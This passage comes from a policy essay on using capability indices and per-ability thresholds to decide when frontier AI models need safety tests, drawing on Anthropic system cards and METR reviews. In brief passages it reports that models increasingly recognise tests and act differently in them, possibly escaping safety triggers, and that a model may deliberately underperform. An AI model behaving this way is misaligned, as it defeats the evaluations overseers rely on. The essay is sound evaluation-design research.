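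The conclusion about Opus 4.7 also loses its support if Anthropic was wrong to clear Mythos Preview, which it did with less confidence than for any earlier model. It relied mainly on staff experience, and on a survey in which one of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. The same applies to Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic (2026) again concluded in the system card that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic did at least compare both models with Mythos Preview, so the argument does not rely on a chain of small steps from one model to the next.

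Risk depends on who can use a model as well as on what it can do. Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available, so a somewhat weaker model released to everyone could be more dangerous than Mythos Preview. This matters most for weapons, where Anthropic assessed Opus 4.7 without relying on its place in the index.

Later system cards use similar comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. The word "overall" leaves room for exceptions, and Opus 5's hacking skills are uneven. According to the review *Claude Opus 5*, it finds software flaws about as well as Anthropic's Mythos model but is much worse at exploiting them. In the card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on "almost all" of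 its cyber evaluations, which falls just short of dominance. Anthropic's argument about Opus 5 rests on both the comparison with Fable 5 and a search for new signs of misalignment, which found none of concern.

Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty in the index. It tested this by recalculating the scores 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and by removing whole families of tests. These checks show how much the score depends on which existing tests are included, but not how a blind spot shared by all of them would affect it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own scores.

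### What METR made of the evidence

In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model" automating research was very low. This claim depends on comparing the capabilities of different models. METR agreed with it in a review of the report, but found the report's evidence inadequate. METR also noted that the claim did not extend to Mythos Preview, which was more capable.

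Most of METR's objections concerned the starting point, Opus 4.6, rather than the step down to weaker models. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was a chance below 50%. The survey therefore could not distinguish someone who thought the chance was 40% from someone who thought it was zero. Anthropic had also followed up with five people who first gave higher answers. In its original review, METR (2026) added that the report had counted one missing answer as negative.

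METR was willing to agree only because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of automated research. Results from the capability index, which Anthropic shared privately, helped somewhat but were not enough. METR also objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration, which could still happen if AI did all the experiments and engineering while people chose the direction.

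Comparisons of rank cannot answer that last objection, because it concerns the speed of a company's research and not the ability of one model.

### Comparing rates of progress

Anthropic's policy now has two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. One is a fixed standard, which a model meets if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

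The second route compares rates, so it depends on the distances between scores, which Lewis considers much less secure than their order. If the best index score rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next, progress seems to have doubled. But if points near the top of the scale represent half as much real improvement, progress has not sped up at all. Anthropic defines doubling as achieving two years of progress at the old rate in one year. This avoids some of the problem, but someone still has to predict from a trend line what those two years would have brought.

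The policy handles small steps well because its baseline stays in the past. The baseline is the fastest rate of progress that lasted for at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. If Anthropic instead compared each year with the year before, progress could speed up by 40% a year without ever counting as a doubling, even though after three years it would be about 2.7 times as fast as at the start. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic makes a looser comparison, citing capabilities "on the expected trendline of improvement" as part of its evidence on AI research. That is reassuring only if the trendline comes from a fixed period. If Anthropic redrew the line after every release, it could bend upwards gradually and each new model would still be on it.

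By November 2026, the evidence was close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that a companion study by METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times, which extends well below and above the required doubling. He adds that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same study that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

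Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic then reached two conclusions that seem contradictory but can both be true, because its policy covers progress it expects as well as progress it has observed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, describes the model as not meeting the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Mowshowitz still objects to the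 decision about Mythos 5.2 because of METR's estimate.

The two documents show a limit of Anthropic's reasoning for Opus 4.7. A company can cross this threshold through the combined effect of its tools, staff and computing power, without releasing a model that outranks the previous one. A finding that a new model does not advance the frontier therefore cannot show that the company is still below the threshold.

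Rules about the speed of AI progress may soon matter more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If governments adopt this idea, they will have to choose a scale for measuring progress as well as a limit.

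## Setting thresholds without a single ordering

A safety rule has to identify which models need safeguards or further tests, and it can do that without ranking them all from least to most capable. But if a model gets better at one dangerous ability and no worse at any other, the rule should not become more lenient.

### A condition that any rule should meet

If model X is at least as good as model Y at every dangerous ability, a rule should require for X every safeguard and test it requires for Y, other things being equal. A developer that has already fully tested a model stronger than X could do less work on X, because the reduction would rest on evidence from that testing and not on X's advantage over Y. This requirement to treat X at least as strictly as Y is an inference from the idea of dominance, not an established standard.

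A rule's wording can accidentally impose stricter requirements on a weaker model than on a stronger one. Suppose a rule exempts models "about as capable as" a tested model, meaning within 5 points of it. A model 4 points stronger would be exempt, while a model 10 points weaker would need full tests. The European Union's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models avoids this by including the words "or safer".

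METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers to adapt, contains a slip of this kind. It presumes that a model has reached the tier for chemical and biological weapons if it achieves "similar performance" on biology benchmarks to Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those three models had taken precautions in case the models were already dangerous. Read literally, the criterion excludes a much stronger model, which METR surely means to include. Adding "or better" would fix this.

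Averages can break the condition too. Suppose a model scores 80% on each of two tests, and its successor scores the same on both but can also attempt a third, where it gets 20%. The average over attempted tests drops from 80% to 60%. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on developers' practices, warns that a model with a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, can look less capable on traditional benchmarks and may need a separate assessment.

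A limit on pretraining loss alone can also fail, because it can apply to the weaker of two models but not the stronger, as with GPT-4.5 and o3.

Even a well-worded rule relies on measured scores, which can fall while real ability rises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models are increasingly likely to recognise tests and behave differently in them. This matters most where good behaviour in a test can cancel a trigger. The EU's Joint Research Centre proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks. If both triggers must be met before more work is required, a model that got better at recognising the safety tests could avoid that work. This would not happen if either trigger were enough, because good behaviour on the safety tests would not cancel the capability trigger.

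### A separate limit for each dangerous ability

The simplest design sets a limit for each dangerous ability and requires safeguards for any model that reaches at least one limit. The table applies this rule to the three profiles that formed a majority cycle earlier and to a fourth model, D.

| Model | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Reaches 3 on any ability | Total | Reaches a total of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
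| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes | 6 | No |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes | 6 | No |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | Yes | 6 | No |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | No | 6 | No |

Separate limits of 3 on each ability catch all three specialists, even though A, B and C have no majority order. A limit of 7 on the total catches none of them. Lowering it to 6 would catch all three, but also D, which isn't especially good at anything. Changing the weights doesn't help, because D's score on each ability is the average of the other three. Its weighted total is therefore the average of theirs, so D reaches any limit that A, B and C all reach.

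Both rules meet the condition, since an improvement cannot bring a model back below a limit or lower its total. But the condition is only a minimum, because a rule can meet it and still miss every specialist.

Separate limits are also the established approach. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that a risk threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed it. METR's template gives examples of thresholds this specific. A model reaches the hacking tier if it succeeds half the time at challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. It reaches the AI research tier if it can complete eight-hour machine-learning projects half the time, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. Sabotage has its own tier because a model's skill at sabotage may differ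 from its skill at hacking or research.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that regulators first decide how much risk is acceptable and then use that to help set capability thresholds, since a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than the risk it poses. Suppose a government will accept at most a 1% chance per year of a certain attack succeeding and expects 20 groups to attempt it independently each year. Each group's chance of success must then stay below about 0.05%. If a group without AI has a 0.01% chance, the threshold should be set where a model makes success five times as likely. The inputs to such a calculation are usually very uncertain, but none of them requires a ranking of models.

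Separate limits take more work to apply because each one needs its own tests, and each added test raises the chance of a false alarm. If every test wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time and the errors are independent, at least one of three tests will flag it 14% of the time, and at least one of ten will flag it 40% of the time.

People can also use several models together. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments that clear a model if it lacks a skill that experts consider essential for an attack. If one model is good at generating ideas but poor at carrying them out, and another is the reverse, each could be cleared even though an attacker using both would have all the necessary skills. A and C would be such a pair if an attack needed a score of 3 on both ability 1 and ability 2.

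A rule triggered by any single ability works fairly well even when models are combined. If a pair does each task only as well as the better of its two models, any pair that reaches a limit contains a model that reaches it alone. This isn't true of a limit on the total score. A and C total 6 each, but their best scores together are 3, 3 and 2, so the pair would reach a limit of 8 that neither model reaches alone. Real pairs may do better on a task than either model, so the single-ability rule gives only partial protection.

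Separate limits work least well for a model that is strong in every ability. A model that scored 2.9 on all three would stay below every limit, although it might be far more dangerous than one that scored 3, 0 and 0. Setting the limit on a whole dangerous task instead of its component skills partly addresses this. The Forum describes simulations in which novices attempt the main steps of an attack, using safe substitutes, with and without the model's help. It considers these the most realistic tests, but also "extremely resource intensive". It suggests running them periodically and applying the results to representative models, which still requires comparing one model with another.

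### Exemptions only for dominated models

A developer can make that comparison safely if it excuses a new model from full tests only when a fully tested reference model at least equals it on every relevant ability. The EU's Code of Practice already has roughly this exemption. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code's safety chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide.

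This design meets the condition because "at least as good on every ability" is transitive, so a reference model that exempts X also exempts Y.

The Game Arena scores give a rough idea of how often the exemption would apply, though chess, poker and Werewolf are not dangerous abilities. If all the other models had already gone through full tests, five of the eight models that played all three games would qualify, because at least one other model dominates each of them. If the rule also required that the confidence intervals not overlap in any game, only Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini would qualify.

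Developers usually know only their own models well enough to use them as references. In four of the 28 pairs, both models come from the same developer. One model dominates the other in two of these pairs, and only GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-5 mini is clear in all three games. A new flagship model will hardly ever qualify for the exemption, since developers build it to beat its predecessor at something, so the exemption is mainly useful for smaller and cheaper models. This fits the Frontier Model Forum's account that comparing benchmark scores is usually enough for models below the frontier and takes only days.

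The margin for error can favour either exemption or caution. Suppose there are ten independent tests, and the measured difference between two models on each test has a standard error of 2 points. The table shows how often three versions of the rule would exempt each of two models.

| Required on every test | Model 5 points worse on all ten | Model 5 points better on one, far worse on nine |
|---|---|---|
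| No more than 3.3 points above the reference | Almost always | 20% |
| No higher than the reference | 94% | 0.6% |
| At least 3.3 points below the reference | 11% | Almost never |

The first version treats a small measured lead as a tie, so it exempts a model with a dangerous speciality one time in five. The third version almost never does this, but it rejects most of the models that should be exempt. The second version does well here because both models are 5 points from the reference on the tests that matter. If the specialist were only 2 points better than the reference, the second version would exempt it about 16% of the time. More precise measurement would improve all three versions.

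*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises frameworks that compare a new model with earlier AI systems instead of with people or non-AI tools. Growing potential for harm can then look like acceptable progress, and intolerable risks gradually become normal. This is a good reason not to set the threshold by comparing models. It is a weaker objection to the exemption, as long as every reference model has itself passed tests against a fixed standard rather than only qualifying for the exemption.

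A reference model can also turn out to be unsafe. METR's template, following the Code, then gives the developer six months to find another reference or carry out the full process for every model that relied on the first. Until the developer does so, those models remain exempt even though the exemption no longer has a sound basis.

The larger weakness is the phrase "every relevant ability". Testing one more ability can make a model lose its exemption but never gain one, so a developer that chooses its own tests has a reason to choose few. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends general benchmarks, such as mathematical reasoning, that correlate strongly with performance in specialised fields, so that developers need not test every high-risk field exhaustively. This again assumes a single scale, although the Forum acknowledges that two models can do equally well on general tests while one is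 better in a narrow and dangerous field. An outside body could reduce the problem by fixing the list of tests before anyone sees the results.

### Named opponents and the worst case

How well a model hacks or persuades depends on its opponent. For abilities like these, a threshold should name the opponents, and evaluators should report the worst result as well as the average. This design is an inference from the Go experiments and the criticisms below, not an established proposal.

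Two hypothetical models show what an average can hide. The figures are success rates in simulated attacks.

| Target | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched office server | 75% | 35% |
| Hospital network | 14% | 30% |
| Hardened power-grid controls | 1% | 25% |
| Average | 30% | 30% |

A limit on the average treats the two models alike. A 10% limit for attacks on the power grid applies only to Y, which is probably more dangerous. In effect, each target becomes a separate ability with its own limit, so the design meets the condition for the same reason as the first design.

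The attacker matters as much as the target. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* says that developers' thresholds often fail to specify whether the model is helping a novice or an expert, or attacking hardened targets. Tests that leave out expert attackers may underestimate the risk. Developers do simulate different kinds of attacker, according to the Frontier Model Forum. These range from people who use widely known tricks to bypass a model's refusals to well-resourced groups that could remove its safety training. With two kinds of attacker and three targets, evaluators would report six success rates instead of one.

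For a model that defends something, the worst case is the attacker it handles least well. Suppose KataGo beats each of 99 ordinary players 99% of the time and the adversary from the Go experiments 3% of the time. Its average win rate is 98%, which would badly mislead anyone relying on KataGo to hold off a determined opponent.

A threshold for persuasion needs to specify audiences, because a model that changes few minds on average might be very effective with one vulnerable group. Setting a limit is also harder for persuasion than for hacking or AI research. METR's template gives figures for those two but leaves the tier for harmful manipulation blank for developers to fill in.

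Testing a model against more targets costs more and also inflates the highest measured success rate. If a model has a true success rate of 10% against each of 20 targets, and evaluators run 50 trials against each, the highest measured rate will average about 18%. Evaluators can correct for this by repeating the trials against the target with the highest rate and using only the new results.

However, the Go experiments showed that no list of opponents is complete. Evaluators should include an attacker that can study the system and adapt to it, and describe the result as the worst case found so far. The Frontier Model Forum notes that methods for eliciting a model's capabilities keep improving, often soon after its release, and that developers may give their results an expiry date.

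### An index as an alarm

A single index is still useful if a high score or a sudden rise triggers tests and a low score never exempts a model from them. The separate limits and scheduled tests apply whatever the score, so the index is used only to test a model earlier than scheduled, for instance during training.

Some developers already use general measures in this way. The Frontier Model Forum reports that they monitor benchmark scores or perplexity during training, because a large jump may justify immediate tests and tighter security for the rest of the run. An unexpectedly low score may also be worth investigating, since the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming. METR's template schedules light tests at each doubling of effective compute, so a 64-fold increase would mean six rounds of tests. It also suggests testing after each later stage of training and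 before giving a model new tools or wider access, because these changes may increase its abilities without changing its pretraining loss.

Current practice departs from the design at the low end. According to the Forum, some developers let models skip the assessments if their training compute is below a set minimum. Models that are likely to stay well below the frontier on general benchmarks typically skip them too, and the screening itself counts as sufficient evidence of lower risk. This saves a lot of work on models that are almost certainly harmless, but a single number can't show whether a model has specialised abilities. The Forum makes an exception to the compute rule for models that do, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences, but the exception only helps if someone notices such a model.

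New evidence suggests that an alarm based only on perplexity could miss much of the growth in capability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares downloadable reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models predict text equally well. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast (range 35% to 75%) as the best scores among downloadable reasoning models. The best score among leading closed models has been rising by about 15 points a year. If the same share applied to them, capability could rise by nearly 8 points a year without triggering a perplexity alarm. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

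An alarm only prompts tests, so its value depends on what the tests can establish and whether the developer acts on the results. For a leading company, it will also go off so regularly that the effect may be much like testing on a fixed schedule.

### When the tests are too easy

All four designs rely on tests that can distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, but many tests are now saturated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures saturation against the highest observed performance, so a benchmark can be saturated even if no model scores close to 100%.

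When a model solves most of the available tasks, it is hard to show that the model is below a fixed threshold, even if the threshold itself is well defined. If a model fails all of 20 difficult tasks, evaluators can be 95% confident that it would solve at most about 14% of such tasks. If it solves 19, they learn very little about how much harder a task it could solve. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% range was about 60 hours because the model had solved most of the available tasks. Those results could not rule out that the model had reached a 40-hour threshold.

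Harder tests take a lot of expert time to develop. Timing two human experts on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, and models may catch up before the test is ready. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) offers a partial alternative. It finds that records of how models solve easy tasks contain information about how they will do on harder ones, even when nearly all the answers are correct. The method uses earlier models as reference points, so it may be less reliable for a model that works in a new way.

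Saturation affects the designs differently. With separate limits, a model that answers nearly every test question correctly reaches the limit and triggers safeguards, so the error is on the side of caution. Developers have already accepted this by adding safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. But harmless models may also need safeguards, and developers need harder tests to tell when a model reaches the next limit.

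An exemption can be dangerous if it covers a new model that is more capable than the reference model. If both models score 98% on every test, they look equal, although the new one may be far better at tasks the tests don't include. A rule that accepts ties would exempt it. The strictest version in the table above would not, because it requires the new model to score clearly lower. A simpler safeguard is to let saturated tests count against an exemption but never in favour of one.

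### Whether a rough common scale is worth its errors

The practical reason to use a single number is that competing companies might agree on it. Pachocki wants a measure that can "inform shared safety standards", and considers the need urgent enough to justify giving competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress. He suggests that one milestone for passing a limit could be a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

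Some observers who see the flaws still support the idea. thezvi says that perplexity misses "at least half the picture", but he finds it highly useful and wants every leading developer to publish its figures. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Kaplan presents his objections as drawbacks that a complete system would have to mitigate.

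A rough scale is good enough for some purposes, such as slowing the whole field down, where misordering two similar models matters little. But errors that consistently favour one company could make an agreement hard to reach. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which would make them look closer to any fixed limit. thezvi suggests starting by tracking each company's progress over time, which avoids most of this problem as long as the company keeps measuring in the same way.

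It is also unclear what any given limit would prevent. thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A limit could therefore be far too high for one danger and needlessly low for another. If the result for downloadable models applies more widely, Ivanov's estimate implies that capping perplexity could slow progress by at most about half.

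These are good reasons to add a common limit but keep the separate ones. A developer would have to stop or add safeguards on reaching either kind of limit, so a model below the common limit would still have to pass the tests for each danger. An index measured on finished models would be a better basis for the common limit than loss, because it also reflects the gains from later training.

Companies can also agree on thresholds without a common number. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have broadly similar thresholds for help with biological weapons, although they don't apply one shared test. Agreeing on a shared test for each danger would probably be harder than agreeing on a single number, but it would address the dangers directly.
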